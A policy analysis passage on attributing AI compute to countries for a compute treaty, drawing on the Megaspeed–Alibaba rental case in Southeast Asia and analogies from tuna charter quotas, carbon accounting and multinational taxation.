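Resellers can make a user account too high or credit computing power to the wrong country. Suppose a Malaysian reseller rents 5,000 H100e and rents 4,500 of them on to a Chinese lab. If both report what they rented, the accounts show 9,500 H100e where only 5,000 exist. Each company should instead report what it bought minus what it resold, which gives 500 for Malaysia and 4,500 for China. If the reseller does not disclose the lab, all 5,000 count for Malaysia. The November rule covers "direct or indirect" access, so renting through a reseller still requires a licence, but enforcing the rule depends on someone finding out about the lab.

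A shell company can hide the customer even without a reseller. The Next Web reports that Alibaba rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia from the Singapore firm Megaspeed. According to documents that Bloomberg reviewed, it does so through a Singapore shell under a Cayman Islands entity that Alibaba ultimately owns. The chip-hours would count for Singapore by the customer's place of incorporation, but for China under the ultimate-parent test, provided that the operator traces the ownership through the Cayman Islands.

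Some customers reserve chips and leave them idle. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) summarises a story, based on three unnamed sources, that Chinese companies were trying to secure foreign capacity before Washington tightened its rules. A company that hurries to book capacity may not need all of it at once. Counting only busy chips could lower the totals greatly, since ChinaTalk's demand-based estimate assumed that just 20% of the Chinese fleet was in use at any moment. It would be safer to count reserved hours, because the customer can start using them without notice and a contract is easier to audit than a processor's workload.

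The line between renting chips and buying a model's output is blurred. When a French bank sends questions to an American lab's model, the lab chooses the model and the bank only receives answers, so it makes sense to count the chip-hours for the United States. When the bank runs its own software on rented servers, they should count for France. But many cloud companies offer fine-tuning, in which the provider trains a custom version of a model on the customer's data. A lab can also buy millions of answers from a rival's model and train its own model on them, a technique called distillation, and so gain capability from chips it never rented. A workable test is whether the customer can decide what program the chips run. This test would not cover distillation, so a treaty meant to address it would need a separate rule for the sale of model outputs.

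The last difficulty is that a lab can train abroad and take the model home. If the Chinese lab rented 6,000 H100e for 100 days at 40% of peak speed, it could do about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Averaged over the year, this would add only 1,644 H100e to China's account, and it would add nothing the next year, though the lab would still have the model. A model with a trillion parameters stored at 8 bits each would take up about a terabyte, which fits on one ordinary drive. A user account therefore also needs either a limit on individual training runs or a running total of chip-hours that does not reset each January.

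AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports a forecast by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Chinese labs may respond to the November rule by training their models at home and running them overseas. A count by location would then include China's training capacity but miss much of its inference, while a count by user would include both.

### What customer checks and usage records can show

The Biden administration proposed a know-your-customer rule for American cloud companies and their foreign resellers. It would also have required reports of certain large training runs by foreigners. The H200 export rule of January 2026, published in the Federal Register, requires Chinese buyers of the chips to screen remote users as a condition of the licence. The November rule goes further and requires checks on who owns or controls each customer.

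These checks establish who signed the contract, who pays and, if the documents are accurate, who owns the customer, but not who logs in. An IP address gives some evidence of where a user is, but a Chinese engineer can connect through a server in Singapore, and a Singaporean engineer can work for a Chinese lab.

Usage records are better for measuring quantities. Cloud companies keep detailed bills because they charge by time, and inspectors could compare these with the building's capacity and electricity use. The example hall can supply 87.6 million chip-hours a year. If its invoices and declared internal use add up to 70 million, but its electricity use suggests that it ran nearly full, about 17.6 million chip-hours are unaccounted for, equivalent to 2,000 H100e running all year.

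This comparison can reveal missing customers but not false names, because the totals would still match if an invoice named a shell company instead of Alibaba. Matching the seller's records with the buyer's would help. If the US cloud company declared 52.6 million chip-hours for a Chinese lab, the lab could confirm or dispute the number, which would also protect China against American companies that exaggerated Chinese use. But a lab that wanted to hide its use would not declare it.

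Operators can often learn something about the work as well, because they can measure power and network traffic without reading the customer's data. Large training runs keep many chips busy together for weeks with heavy traffic between them, while demand for inference tends to rise and fall with users' working hours. These patterns are only hints, and a customer could disguise them, though doing so would slow the work somewhat.

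Stan notes that American companies' data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries can receive chips without the new country-based licence if someone files monthly reports. If those reports gave each customer's ultimate parent company and chip-hours, US officials could use them to build part of a count of computing use by customer, though other governments would still have to decide whether to believe it.

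### How tuna commissions count chartered boats

Fisheries managers have dealt with a similar split between owner and user. A fishing boat's catch normally counts against the quota of its flag state, the country where the boat is registered. But companies also charter boats from other countries, and those boats then fish for one country while registered in another.

In 2002, the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas, which sets catch limits, adopted a rule that counts a chartered boat's catch against the quota of the country that charters it. The flag state has to consent, both countries must notify the commission of the charter, and a boat can't fish under two charters at the same time. The flag state remains responsible for controlling the boat, even though the catch counts against the other country's quota.

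In the example hall, the owner's country corresponds to the flag state, and the lab corresponds to the charterer. The lab's 6,000 H100e would count for China, but the United States would still be responsible for the cloud company's conduct. The notification rule would carry over well, because chip-hours are less likely to be counted twice or missed when both governments have registered the contract. Annual catch quotas are also a better model for chip-hours than limits on tanks, because they add up what each country has taken over the year, and a boat's catch still counts after the boat leaves.

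Pacific tuna fishing shows how a country with spare quota can help another exceed its limit. The United States has a limit on how much bigeye tuna its longline boats may catch in the western and central Pacific, but US Pacific territories such as Guam and the Northern Mariana Islands are treated separately. Under American rules, Hawaii's boats can pay a territory to have some of their catch counted as the territory's. The Hawaii fleet reached the American limit in August 2015, and boats resumed fishing that autumn under an agreement with the Northern Marianas. Environmental groups sued, but a federal judge upheld the arrangement.

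A Chinese lab at its cap could likewise rent computing time from a Malaysian reseller that had room under Malaysia's. To prevent this, a treaty would have to attribute the computing time to the company that decides what the chips run and keeps the results, regardless of who holds the contract. Fisheries inspectors have an easier job because they can weigh the fish at the dock in Honolulu, while a trained model can leave Johor over an ordinary internet connection.

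## Whose compute is in the Chinese-linked data centres of Southeast Asia?

At least 29 of 85 large data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand have Chinese owners or customers, according to a New York Times analysis summarised in *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* (Faisal, 2026). Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, estimates that 32% of the four countries' running capacity has known links to China. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the share would be 63%.

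Neither estimate would work as a count of each country's AI compute, because both mix ownership with use. A data centre with a Chinese shareholder and American customers counts the same as one with an American owner and Chinese customers. The figures also include data centres full of ordinary servers rather than AI chips.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about 1 million H100e of AI chips abroad, and Garcia Herrero reports that two-thirds of China's overseas rental demand is in Southeast Asia. That would be roughly 670,000 H100e in Southeast Asia, or 3% of the world's stock. Counting by location assigns these chips to the host countries, while counting by user assigns them to China.

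### Why Johor?

Singapore is the region's digital hub, but it imports water and power (Fortune, 2025), and in 2019 it stopped approving new data centres. It has since released capacity in small amounts, such as 200 megawatts in August 2026. A September 2026 article on the Chinese business site Huxiu reports that land in Johor costs between a twentieth and a fiftieth of the Singapore price, and electricity about half. Johor had 1,110 megawatts of data-centre capacity running in the first half of 2026, of which 0.7% was vacant.

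According to Huxiu, builders with Chinese backing finish a data centre in 8 to 12 months, compared with 24 to 36 for Western competitors, mainly because they assemble much of it in factories. One Johor site, Sedenak Tech Park, was a textile complex in 2020. Nikkei Asia's *Malaysia's data center boom* lists ByteDance, Oracle and Singapore's Keppel among the companies now building there.

The Star's *How Malaysia's data centres became the engine powering China's AI ambitions* (2025) cites analysts who say Chinese companies also came to Malaysia for its stable relations with China and its access to chips that US export controls keep out of China.

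Announced capacity is a poor guide to how much computing happens in Malaysia. The national electricity company had approved 8.3 gigawatts for 59 data-centre projects and connected 4.5 gigawatts, but the data centres were drawing only about 1.05 gigawatts. Counting approved power would therefore overstate what is running by a factor of nearly eight.

### How Chinese companies reach the chips

The US headquarters test restricts what Chinese companies can buy even outside China, so they mostly use chips that belong to someone else. The technology site TechSpot describes long-term leases and usage agreements under which local or international operators keep legal control of the hardware.

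Several countries can have a stake in a single data centre, as Bridge Data Centres shows. The American firm Bain Capital helped establish Bridge in 2017, and in 2022 Bridge opened a facility in Malaysia for ByteDance. In 2025 it secured about $2.8 billion from international banks, including JPMorgan and Citigroup, and its backers include California's public pension fund. Garcia Herrero still classes Bridge as a China-linked operator because ByteDance is so important to its business. These ties don't determine whose chips are inside, because the landlord's nationality doesn't matter under any of the four bases.

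In a second arrangement, a neocloud buys the chips and rents them to the Chinese company. Aolani, a Singaporean neocloud, planned to lease computing power to ByteDance in this way, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia*.

There is no complete public figure for ByteDance's capacity in Malaysia, but Aolani's plans give some idea of the scale. Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026) reports that Aolani had committed to about 80 megawatts in Malaysia in 2026 and signed letters of intent for another 500. Eighty megawatts of recent Nvidia chips would be about 76,000 H100e, which is the most ByteDance could get from the 2026 commitment, in addition to its other capacity. Bridge and DayOne, the region's two biggest operators, are linked to China mainly through ByteDance, and together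 they hold 35% of the capacity of the ten largest operators.

Companies can also carry their data to the chips. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models in local data centres and take them home, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune (2025) summarises. The chips never moved, so customs records would not reveal the Chinese use, and there may have been very little internet traffic to China either. An inspector would need the rental contract to identify the user.

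### What the records show about Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singapore neocloud that rents chips to Alibaba, is the best-documented case. It began as the Singapore subsidiary of 7Road, a Chinese gaming group. According to Thairath, 7Road sold it to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Megaspeed's founder. On paper, the sale left Megaspeed without a Chinese parent.

Customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia show that Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. That was about 136,000 chips, more than half of them from the advanced Blackwell series. If each Blackwell chip counts as 2.5 H100e and each of the others as one, the total is roughly 240,000 H100e, or 24 times the example hall. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* traced most of an early $2 billion in purchases to the US branch of a Chinese company already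 under American sanctions.

In December 2026, Reuters described internal records of 110 Megaspeed contract approvals from 2024 and 2025. The approvals add up to US$13.3 billion, but this includes deposits, loans and amendments to earlier deals, so Megaspeed spent far less than that on chips. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) carries the main report, and The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) lists the largest entries.

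The main customer in the records is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. The main supplier is Aivres, a Californian company with ownership links to the Chinese server maker Inspur. Some of the numbers on the two sides match:

- Apex has a $445 million agreement for 2,248 "computing modules", and Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ordered 2,248 servers with Nvidia H200 chips from Aivres.
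- Another Apex agreement adds 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity. Speedmatrix ordered 249 systems with Nvidia's GB300 chips, and 44,820 divided by 249 is exactly 180. A system of this kind holds 72 chips of about 2.5 H100e each, and an H100 performs about one petaflop at 16 bits, so one system supplies about 180 petaflops.

The matches suggest that Megaspeed bought this hardware with Alibaba in mind, but Reuters could not establish which deals went through, who ultimately used the chips or whether the companies obtained any US licences they needed.

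Alibaba's subsidiary also seems to have provided much of the money. One entry shows a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 systems, or about $3.4 million each. Speedmatrix's GB300 order came to about $3.8 million per system with additional components. *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) describes corporate records in which Speedmatrix pledged IT and network equipment to Apex in June 2024. The pledge was still active on 11 November 2026.

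A pledge gives Apex a claim on the equipment if Speedmatrix breaks certain obligations, but it doesn't make Apex the owner. But a customer that pays most of a chip's price in advance and holds a claim on it bears much of an owner's risk. Under a test of economic ownership, some of Megaspeed's chips might therefore count as China's.

The records also contain about $300 million of cloud-services agreements between Megaspeed's subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia. Anyone who adds up rental contracts to calculate a user account could count those chip-hours twice.

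### What remains alleged

Before November 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent Nvidia chips outside China legally, although buying chips on a Chinese company's behalf could break the rules. Shipping restricted chips into China without a licence is smuggling. When chips are counted by location, a chip in Johor rented by a Chinese company stays in Malaysia's total, while one smuggled into China should move to China's.

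The evidence that Megaspeed smuggled chips is much weaker than the evidence that it rented them out. The records Reuters reviewed don't show any hardware reaching China. In October 2025, Senator Cotton's office (2025) published a letter to the Commerce Department that called Megaspeed "yet another case of diversion". In May 2026, the research firm Culper alleged that Alibaba may have financed Megaspeed's purchases with billions of dollars. Culper had bet against Nvidia's shares, so it stood to gain if investors believed the report. The pledge and the deposits support its claim about financing, but they aren't evidence of smuggling.

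On 23 November 2026 the US government put Megaspeed and Apex on the Entity List over concerns that they might divert chips to unauthorised users. Officials could do this on the basis of those concerns alone, without proving a crime. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Alibaba says Apex has never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions.

*Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (Soeriaatmadja, 2026) reports that police raided the company's Indonesian subsidiary after the FBI asked for help tracing Nvidia chips. They found racks but no AI chips. Megaspeed may never have installed any there, and police can't tell from empty racks whether the missing chips are in a warehouse, in China or in another country. If Indonesia's import records list chips that aren't in the country, a location account based on those records would be wrong.

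Other cases involve people or companies connected with Megaspeed or its customers. Bloomberg reported in November that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder (carried by Free Malaysia Today, 2026). Fulcrum's *The US-China AI Chip War* describes a Bangkok company that US authorities accused in May of helping divert billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia servers to Chinese companies, including Alibaba.

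### Three sites under the four bases

| Site in Malaysia | Location | Ownership | Control | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 megawatts that Speedmatrix leased from DayOne | Malaysia, presumably | Singapore, by Megaspeed's headquarters; Alibaba has a claim on some Speedmatrix equipment | Speedmatrix for the chips and DayOne for the building; **Alibaba's rights unknown** | **Unknown**; Alibaba is Megaspeed's main customer |
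| Aolani's 80 megawatts | Malaysia | Singapore, by Aolani's headquarters | Probably Aolani; **ByteDance's rights unknown** | China for ByteDance's share; **size of share unknown** |
| Bridge's hall for ByteDance | Malaysia | **Unknown** | Bridge for the building; **unknown for the chips** | China, if ByteDance is still the tenant |

*Three sites and the countries they would count for. Bold type marks gaps in public records.*

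Only the location column is more or less complete. The space in the Speedmatrix lease would hold about 17,000 H100e, but the tenant's nationality is uncertain. Cheong and Liang call Speedmatrix a Malaysian subsidiary, while Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) describes it as registered in Singapore. The ultimate-parent test would avoid that question, but officials would then need to know who owns Megaspeed now.

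The Bridge row lists the owner as unknown because a tenant in such a hall can bring its own servers or rent them from a third company. ByteDance could also have bought chips before the licence requirement of November 2023 and still be using them there.

### What the governments and Nvidia want

Malaysia has tried to prevent smuggling without driving away Chinese tenants. After the report about the hard drives, its government said it was checking whether a Chinese company was getting around US controls. Since July 2025, anyone exporting high-end chips from Malaysia or shipping them through the country has needed a permit and had to give 30 days' notice, according to Chinascope. A Chinese lab that rents chips in Johor doesn't need a permit, because the chips stay in Malaysia. The permits should make Malaysia's location account more accurate, but they don't show who uses the chips.

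Singapore has investigated the alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips that exporters had declared as bound for Malaysia, Newsio reports. Fulcrum notes that governments across the region still seek data-centre investment from both American and Chinese firms. Their position is understandable, because the investment is large and most of the restrictions on Chinese tenants are American.

The United States sees remote use as a way around its controls, and the Commerce Department was already reviewing it in August 2026. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* links the timing of the November rule partly to a scandal over the Nvidia chief executive's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department and others had pressed for action for months.

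China has denied accusations that Megaspeed's founder worked for its government, calling them a groundless smear, and Reuters could not verify the accusations. Nvidia's policy is to follow export controls and sanctions lists, and it is cooperating with congressional investigations. It had regarded rentals to Chinese customers outside China as part of keeping America's lead in AI, and its chief executive argued that American companies competing abroad would help hold back Chinese rivals. Some security officials and politicians saw the rentals as a loophole. Nvidia has since said that it doesn't plan to sell to Aivres.

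### After the November rule

Before the rule came out, a major Chinese cloud provider discussed reserving Nvidia chips abroad and smaller labs considered doing the same, according to The Business Times' *China AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity amid spy scandal* (2026).

Dell and Supermicro, which build servers around Nvidia's chips, then told buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that Nvidia would not let their orders ship. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* describes the halt as temporary. Data centres with Chinese customers above the rule's threshold have until February to get a licence, but one cloud executive complained that nobody knew how to apply.

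Some bankers also reacted by halting about $500 million of credit for Aolani's project with ByteDance, and ByteDance may abandon the project. Since the end of September, share prices have fallen by more than half at several data-centre companies, including the bitcoin miner Bitdeer. The combined loss is over $3.5 billion, according to the New York Times analysis, though part of the fall came before the rule.

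DayOne is moving to end Speedmatrix's lease. It began contacting its lenders on 24 November, the day after Megaspeed went on the Entity List. It also has its own reason to be careful, because it hopes to sell shares in the United States. Long leases are therefore a weaker guarantee of future use than they seemed. A treaty that assigned rented chips to China for the full length of a contract would produce a wrong count if the landlord ended the contract early.

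Operators now have a strong reason to look for Western tenants. Even before the rule, Aolani was presenting its planned 500 megawatts as capacity for global hyperscalers and AI companies. American companies would be natural replacements because they can qualify for an exemption when they bring in new chips. If an American hyperscaler filled a hall in Johor that ByteDance had left, the chips would still count for Malaysia by location. They would count for the United States by ownership, and the count by use would move from China to the countries of the hyperscaler's customers.

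Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the restrictions would limit Chinese companies' access to advanced computing power and slow their next AI models. It is still unclear how quickly tenants are leaving. Garcia Herrero suggests watching chip rental prices, Malaysia's server imports and American licence approvals. If rental prices fall while new shipments are on hold, that would suggest Chinese tenants are leaving faster than operators can replace them.

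Nvidia will also require overseas buyers to use software that tracks where its chips are. If the software works and governments can see the results, it could show whether 136,000 chips listed in Megaspeed's import records are still in Malaysia and Indonesia. But it would not identify Alibaba, ByteDance or anyone else who logged in from abroad.

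## What does carbon accounting show about counting by place or by consumption?

When a Chinese factory burns coal to make washing machines for German households, climate negotiators assign the emissions to China. Researchers also keep a second set of accounts that assigns them to Germany. Three decades of experience with both methods offer some guidance on counting chips by location or by use.

### Three ways to count emissions

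Countries in the 1992 UN climate convention report inventories of their greenhouse gases on a territorial basis, meaning that emissions count where they occur. The GHG Institute, which trains people to compile inventories, says a country's territory includes "offshore areas over which the country has jurisdiction". Emissions from a steel mill in Poland count toward Poland's total even if the mill's owner is Indian and its customers are German. On this basis, China accounts for 32% of fossil carbon dioxide emissions in 2026, the US for 13% and the EU for 6%, according to CSIRO's *Global carbon dioxide emissions* (2026).

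Statisticians also keep residence-based accounts, which *Estimating the uncertainty of the greenhouse gas emission accounts* (Schulte, Jakobs and Pauliuk, 2024) distinguishes from territorial ones. Residence-based accounts assign emissions to the country where a company or household is economically based, so a Danish shipping line's emissions count for Denmark wherever its ships sail. This resembles counting by owner, but only for things that move. A foreign-owned factory or data hall normally counts as a resident of its host country, so the example hall would still count for Malaysia.

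Consumption-based accounts start from a country's own emissions, subtract those from making its exports and add those from making its imports. The emissions from making a traded product are called "embodied" emissions.

### The input-output method

Products cross borders several times before anyone uses them, so researchers trace them with input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Rodrigues, Moran and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty of Consumption-Based Carbon Accounts*, give the formula for country k:

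Consumption account of k = b′(I − A)⁻¹y_k + h_k

- y_k lists what country k's households, government and investors finally buy from each industry in each country.
- A is a table of the inputs that each industry needs per dollar of output.
- I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The inverse (I − A)⁻¹ gives all the output needed along the supply chain for each dollar of final purchases, including the inputs to the inputs.
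- b lists each industry's emissions per dollar of output. The prime turns the column into a row so that the multiplication gives a single total.
- h_k is what households emit directly, for example from cars and boilers.

Suppose the world has two countries, North and South, each with one industry. North's industry emits 0.2 million tonnes per $1 billion of output and South's emits 1 million. North's industry needs $0.5 billion of South's steel for every $1 billion it produces, and there are no other industrial inputs. North's consumers buy $80 billion of North's goods and $20 billion of South's. South's consumers buy $20 billion of North's goods and $60 billion of South's. Households in each country emit another 10 million tonnes.

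North's consumers therefore need $80 billion of output from North and $60 billion from South ($20 billion of goods and $40 billion of steel). Producing this output emits 16 + 60 = 76 million tonnes, or 86 million with household emissions.

| Million tonnes | North | South | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territorial emissions | 30 | 140 | 170 |
| Emitted at home for the other country's consumers | −4 | −60 | −64 |
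| Emitted in the other country for consumers at home | +60 | +4 | +64 |
| Consumption-based emissions | 86 | 84 | 170 |

*Territorial and consumption accounts in the two-country example.*

South's account includes 10 million tonnes from steel that South exported to North and then bought back inside North's goods. Simply subtracting all exports would have put these emissions on North's account.

### How much the choice matters

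In the classic estimate, Peters, Minx, Weber and Edenhofer (2011) found that the share of the world's carbon dioxide emissions embodied in trade grew from 20% in 1990 to 26% in 2008. Oger's *Beyond the Border* (2026) gives figures for 2023 that imply about 22%, though they cover all greenhouse gases.

| | Territorial (billion tonnes) | Consumption-based (billion tonnes) | Difference | Tonnes per person, territorial and consumption-based |
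|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 15.5 | 14.1 | −9% | 10.9 and 10.0 |
| United States | 5.9 | 6.9 | +17% | 17.5 and 20.5 |
| European Union | 3.3 | 4.0 | +21% | 7.4 and 9.0 |

*Greenhouse gas emissions in 2023, from Oger. The territorial totals for China and the US are calculated from the other columns.*

China's emissions are 2.6 times those of the United States when counted by territory and about twice as large when counted by consumption. The choice of counting rule can matter more for compute, because including the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad along with those inside China raises China's total by more than half.

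Rodrigues and colleagues compared five input-output databases for 2007. The standard deviation between the databases' consumption accounts was 5.5% of the average for the US, 9% for China, and from 2% to 16% across countries. The 9% difference between China's territorial and consumption accounts is therefore about the size of the uncertainty in its consumption account. The direction of the difference is still not in doubt, because much of the uncertainty comes from emissions data that both accounts use.

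Tracing emissions through trade doesn't necessarily add much error. Schulte and colleagues found that uncertainty about emissions tended to shrink in the consumption accounts, probably because errors in different countries partly cancelled out. But their analysis left out errors in the trade tables, and Rodrigues and colleagues warn against assuming that errors cancel.

### Leakage and the EU's border charge

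The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 capped the emissions of developed countries only. According to *CO2 embodied in trade*, people suspected that factories would move to countries without caps and export their products back. Each capped country would then seem to make progress while the world's emissions stayed the same or rose.

Economists express leakage as the rise in emissions elsewhere divided by the cut at home. Branger and Quirion pooled 25 modelling studies in 2014 and found rates of roughly 5% to 25%. The average was 14%, which means that if a group of countries cut 100 tonnes, emissions elsewhere would rise by about 14. Studies of actual policies have had mixed results. Aichele and Felbermayr estimated in 2015 that Kyoto commitments had increased the carbon embodied in imports from uncapped countries by about 8%. Naegele and Zaklan found no evidence in 2019 that the EU's carbon market had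 caused leakage in manufacturing, though companies had received many permits free and the carbon price had been low.

Leakage would probably be much higher for chips. A steelmaker that moves abroad has to build a new mill and ship heavy goods home, while a lab can use a foreign data centre remotely. Also, as long as buyers want more chips than factories can make, any chip that a capped country gives up will go to another buyer, so leakage could approach 100% unless the agreement also limits production or other countries' purchases.

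The EU addresses leakage with its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism. Since January 2026, importers of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity have had to pay for embodied emissions at a price tied to the EU's carbon market, less any carbon price already paid abroad. Branger and Quirion found an average leakage rate of 6% in models with border charges of this kind, compared with 14% in models without them. The European Commission has proposed covering more products from 2028, but Oger notes that some imports, such as fossil gas, are hard to handle this way.

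The EU kept its territorial targets and applied consumption accounting only to a few products that are easy to measure. A compute agreement could similarly count chips by location and impose charges or restrictions on AI services from uncapped data centres. Enforcement would be harder than for steel, because officials can't tell from a model's answers where the chips are. The seller would have to declare the data centre and the chip-hours, and officials would need a way to check the declaration.

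### Ships and planes that count for nobody

Countries report emissions from fuel for international shipping and aviation separately and leave them out of their national totals. In 1996 the climate convention's scientific advisory body considered eight options for allocating these emissions. The options included assigning them to the country that sold the fuel, the country of the ship's operator or flag, the countries of departure or arrival, and the country of the cargo's owner.

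Each rule would have assigned some countries emissions far out of proportion to their economies. Counting by fuel sales would have added around three times Singapore's own territorial emissions to its account. Counting by flag would have assigned the emissions of much of the world's fleet to Panama and Liberia. Governments couldn't agree on a rule, and the Kyoto Protocol instead required developed countries to pursue cuts through the UN's shipping and aviation agencies.

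Shipping now causes about 3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. In 2025 its UN agency, the International Maritime Organization, approved a draft fuel standard and a charge on excess emissions. It postponed adopting them after the United States threatened supporters with sanctions, and on 4 December 2026 it postponed the decision again (ABC News, *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions*, 2026). Delegates did agree on an outline for a new text, which Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes as weaker than the earlier measures. Under the outline, the first compliance period would begin in 2030, 33 years after Kyoto (Gao, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, 2026).

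Because no country's total included emissions from this fuel, no government had to cut them to meet a national target. Objections to carbon pricing itself, from the United States and Saudi Arabia, have also contributed to the delay.

Compute negotiators might likewise leave disputed data centres for later, but the gap would be larger than the one in shipping. Data centres that American companies operate outside the United States and China hold roughly 10% of the world's AI compute. Companies would also have a strong reason to hire a foreign operator if chips with one counted for no country. Reporting disputed chips separately would at least show the size of the gap. Our World in Data's *Share of global CO₂ consumption-based emissions* (2026) includes international aviation and shipping in the global total but in no country's figure, so readers can see that the national figures don't add up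 to the whole.

### Why treaty targets stayed territorial

Our World in Data's *How do CO2 emissions compare when we adjust for trade?* explains that consumption accounts can show whether a country cut its emissions or moved them abroad. If its territorial emissions fall while its consumption-based emissions rise, the country is probably offshoring them. Yet the EU, China and the United States have set their climate targets for territorial emissions, although the American target is now suspended.

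One reason to count emissions by place is legal authority. The German government can close a German power station but not a Chinese one that supplies a factory making washing machines for Germany. Under a consumption target, Germany would be responsible for emissions from both.

Consumption targets also weaken the incentive to cut emissions. If South halves its industry's emissions per dollar in the two-country example, it saves 65 million tonnes. A territorial account credits South with the full amount, while a consumption account credits it with only 35 million and gives the other 30 million to North, which did nothing. An importer could reward South by paying for cleaner goods, but that would take a separate arrangement.

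Consumption data also take longer to produce and are less certain. Schulte and colleagues give the lack of reliable uncertainty estimates as an important reason policymakers use consumption accounts less. Oger accepts that the EU's binding targets should remain territorial, partly because the Paris Agreement relies on national inventories, but wants consumption figures reported alongside them.

The argument from authority also applies to chips, but less strongly. If rented chip-hours counted for the renter's country, China could at least give orders to the Chinese lab in the example hall, whereas Germany has no similar power over the manufacturer of its washing machines.

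### An account of embodied compute

The user basis traces computing only as far as the tenant that rents the chips. A true equivalent of consumption accounting would trace it to the people who use the resulting AI services. In the formula, b would become chip-hours per dollar of output, and A would include the AI services that each industry buys. If an Indonesian software firm used a Chinese model to write an app for Australians, some of the chip-hours would count for Australia.

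Counting chips by consumption would require AI companies to report sales by country and the chip-hours behind each service. Trade statistics are too coarse because they put AI services in broad categories such as computer services. They also record payments, so they miss the many people who use chatbots for free. Counting requests or the amount of text processed would work better than counting dollars.

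Suppose the Chinese lab in the example hall uses 3,600 of its 6,000 H100e to answer requests and 2,400 to train new models. Three-quarters of the requests, measured by computing time, come from Indonesia and the rest from China. The Malaysian tenants serve only customers in Malaysia.

Of the 3,600 H100e that answer requests, 2,700 count for Indonesia and 900 for China. There are two ways to count the 2,400 used for training. National accounts usually treat software development as an investment by the country where the developer is based, which would leave all 2,400 with China. Alternatively, the lab's customers could share them in proportion to their requests, on the grounds that the training was for their benefit.

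| Counting rule | Malaysia | China | Indonesia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| User (the tenant) | 4,000 | 6,000 | 0 |
| Embodied compute, training as investment | 4,000 | 3,300 | 2,700 |
| Embodied compute, training shared among customers | 4,000 | 1,500 | 4,500 |

*National accounts for the example hall, in average H100e over a year.*

The last two rows could help show which countries depend on foreign AI, or who benefits from the electricity Malaysia supplies, but they would be a poor basis for a cap. Up to 4,500 H100e would count toward Indonesia's total, though Indonesia couldn't train anything on them and the Chinese lab could end the service at any time. China could lower its count by attracting more foreign users, then switch the same chips to training in a crisis.

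### Where the comparison with carbon fails

A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whether it comes from Texas or Johor, so attributing it to the wrong country changes who has to act or pay, but not the warming. The location and control of chips affect who can use them, so attributing chips to the wrong country misstates what a country can do.

Climate negotiators also care mainly about the world total, while two rivals limiting compute would care about the balance between them as well. A 9% error in China's emissions might be tolerable in a climate agreement, but the same error in a rival's compute could decide whether the other side signs.

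Emissions are a flow that adds up over time, and governments can't easily take them back. CSIRO puts the remaining carbon budget for an even chance of keeping warming below 1.5°C at 150 billion tonnes, less than four years' worth at the current rate. Chips are a stock that lasts for years, so an inspector who finds an undeclared data hall can still have its chips counted or switched off. A completed training run is closer to an emission, because the model remains after the chips are switched off.

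## What does the taxation of multinationals show about dividing one firm among countries?

Like a hyperscaler's chips, a multinational's profit can have ties to several countries. Governments have divided such profits by treaty for about a century. They have tried or drafted rules that divide profit by where a company operates, where it is based and where its customers are, as well as formulas that combine these.

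### Source and residence

A company's foreign profit can usually be taxed by both the source country, where the income arises, and the residence country, where the company belongs. If a German carmaker has a factory in Poland, Poland is the source country and Germany is the residence country. Tax treaties generally let Poland tax the factory's profit first. Germany then exempts that profit or subtracts the Polish tax from the German tax due, so the carmaker doesn't pay twice.

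These claims resemble the location and ownership bases, and a company can fall outside both. In 2013 a US Senate inquiry found that one of Apple's Irish holding companies was not resident anywhere for tax purposes. Under Irish law, residence depended on where managers ran the company, which was the United States, while under American law it depended on where the company was incorporated, which was Ireland. The holding company had $30 billion of income from 2009 to 2012 and paid no corporate income tax to any national government. Chips could fall outside a compute treaty in the same way if two parties used different tests for a company's nationality.

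### When a server counts as a place of business

Hebous, Crowley and colleagues (2026), in *Taxing Cross-Border Services*, explain that since 1928 a country has generally been able to tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has enough of a physical presence there. The usual test is a "permanent establishment", such as an office, branch or factory. The main guidance on what qualifies comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, in the commentary on its model tax treaty.

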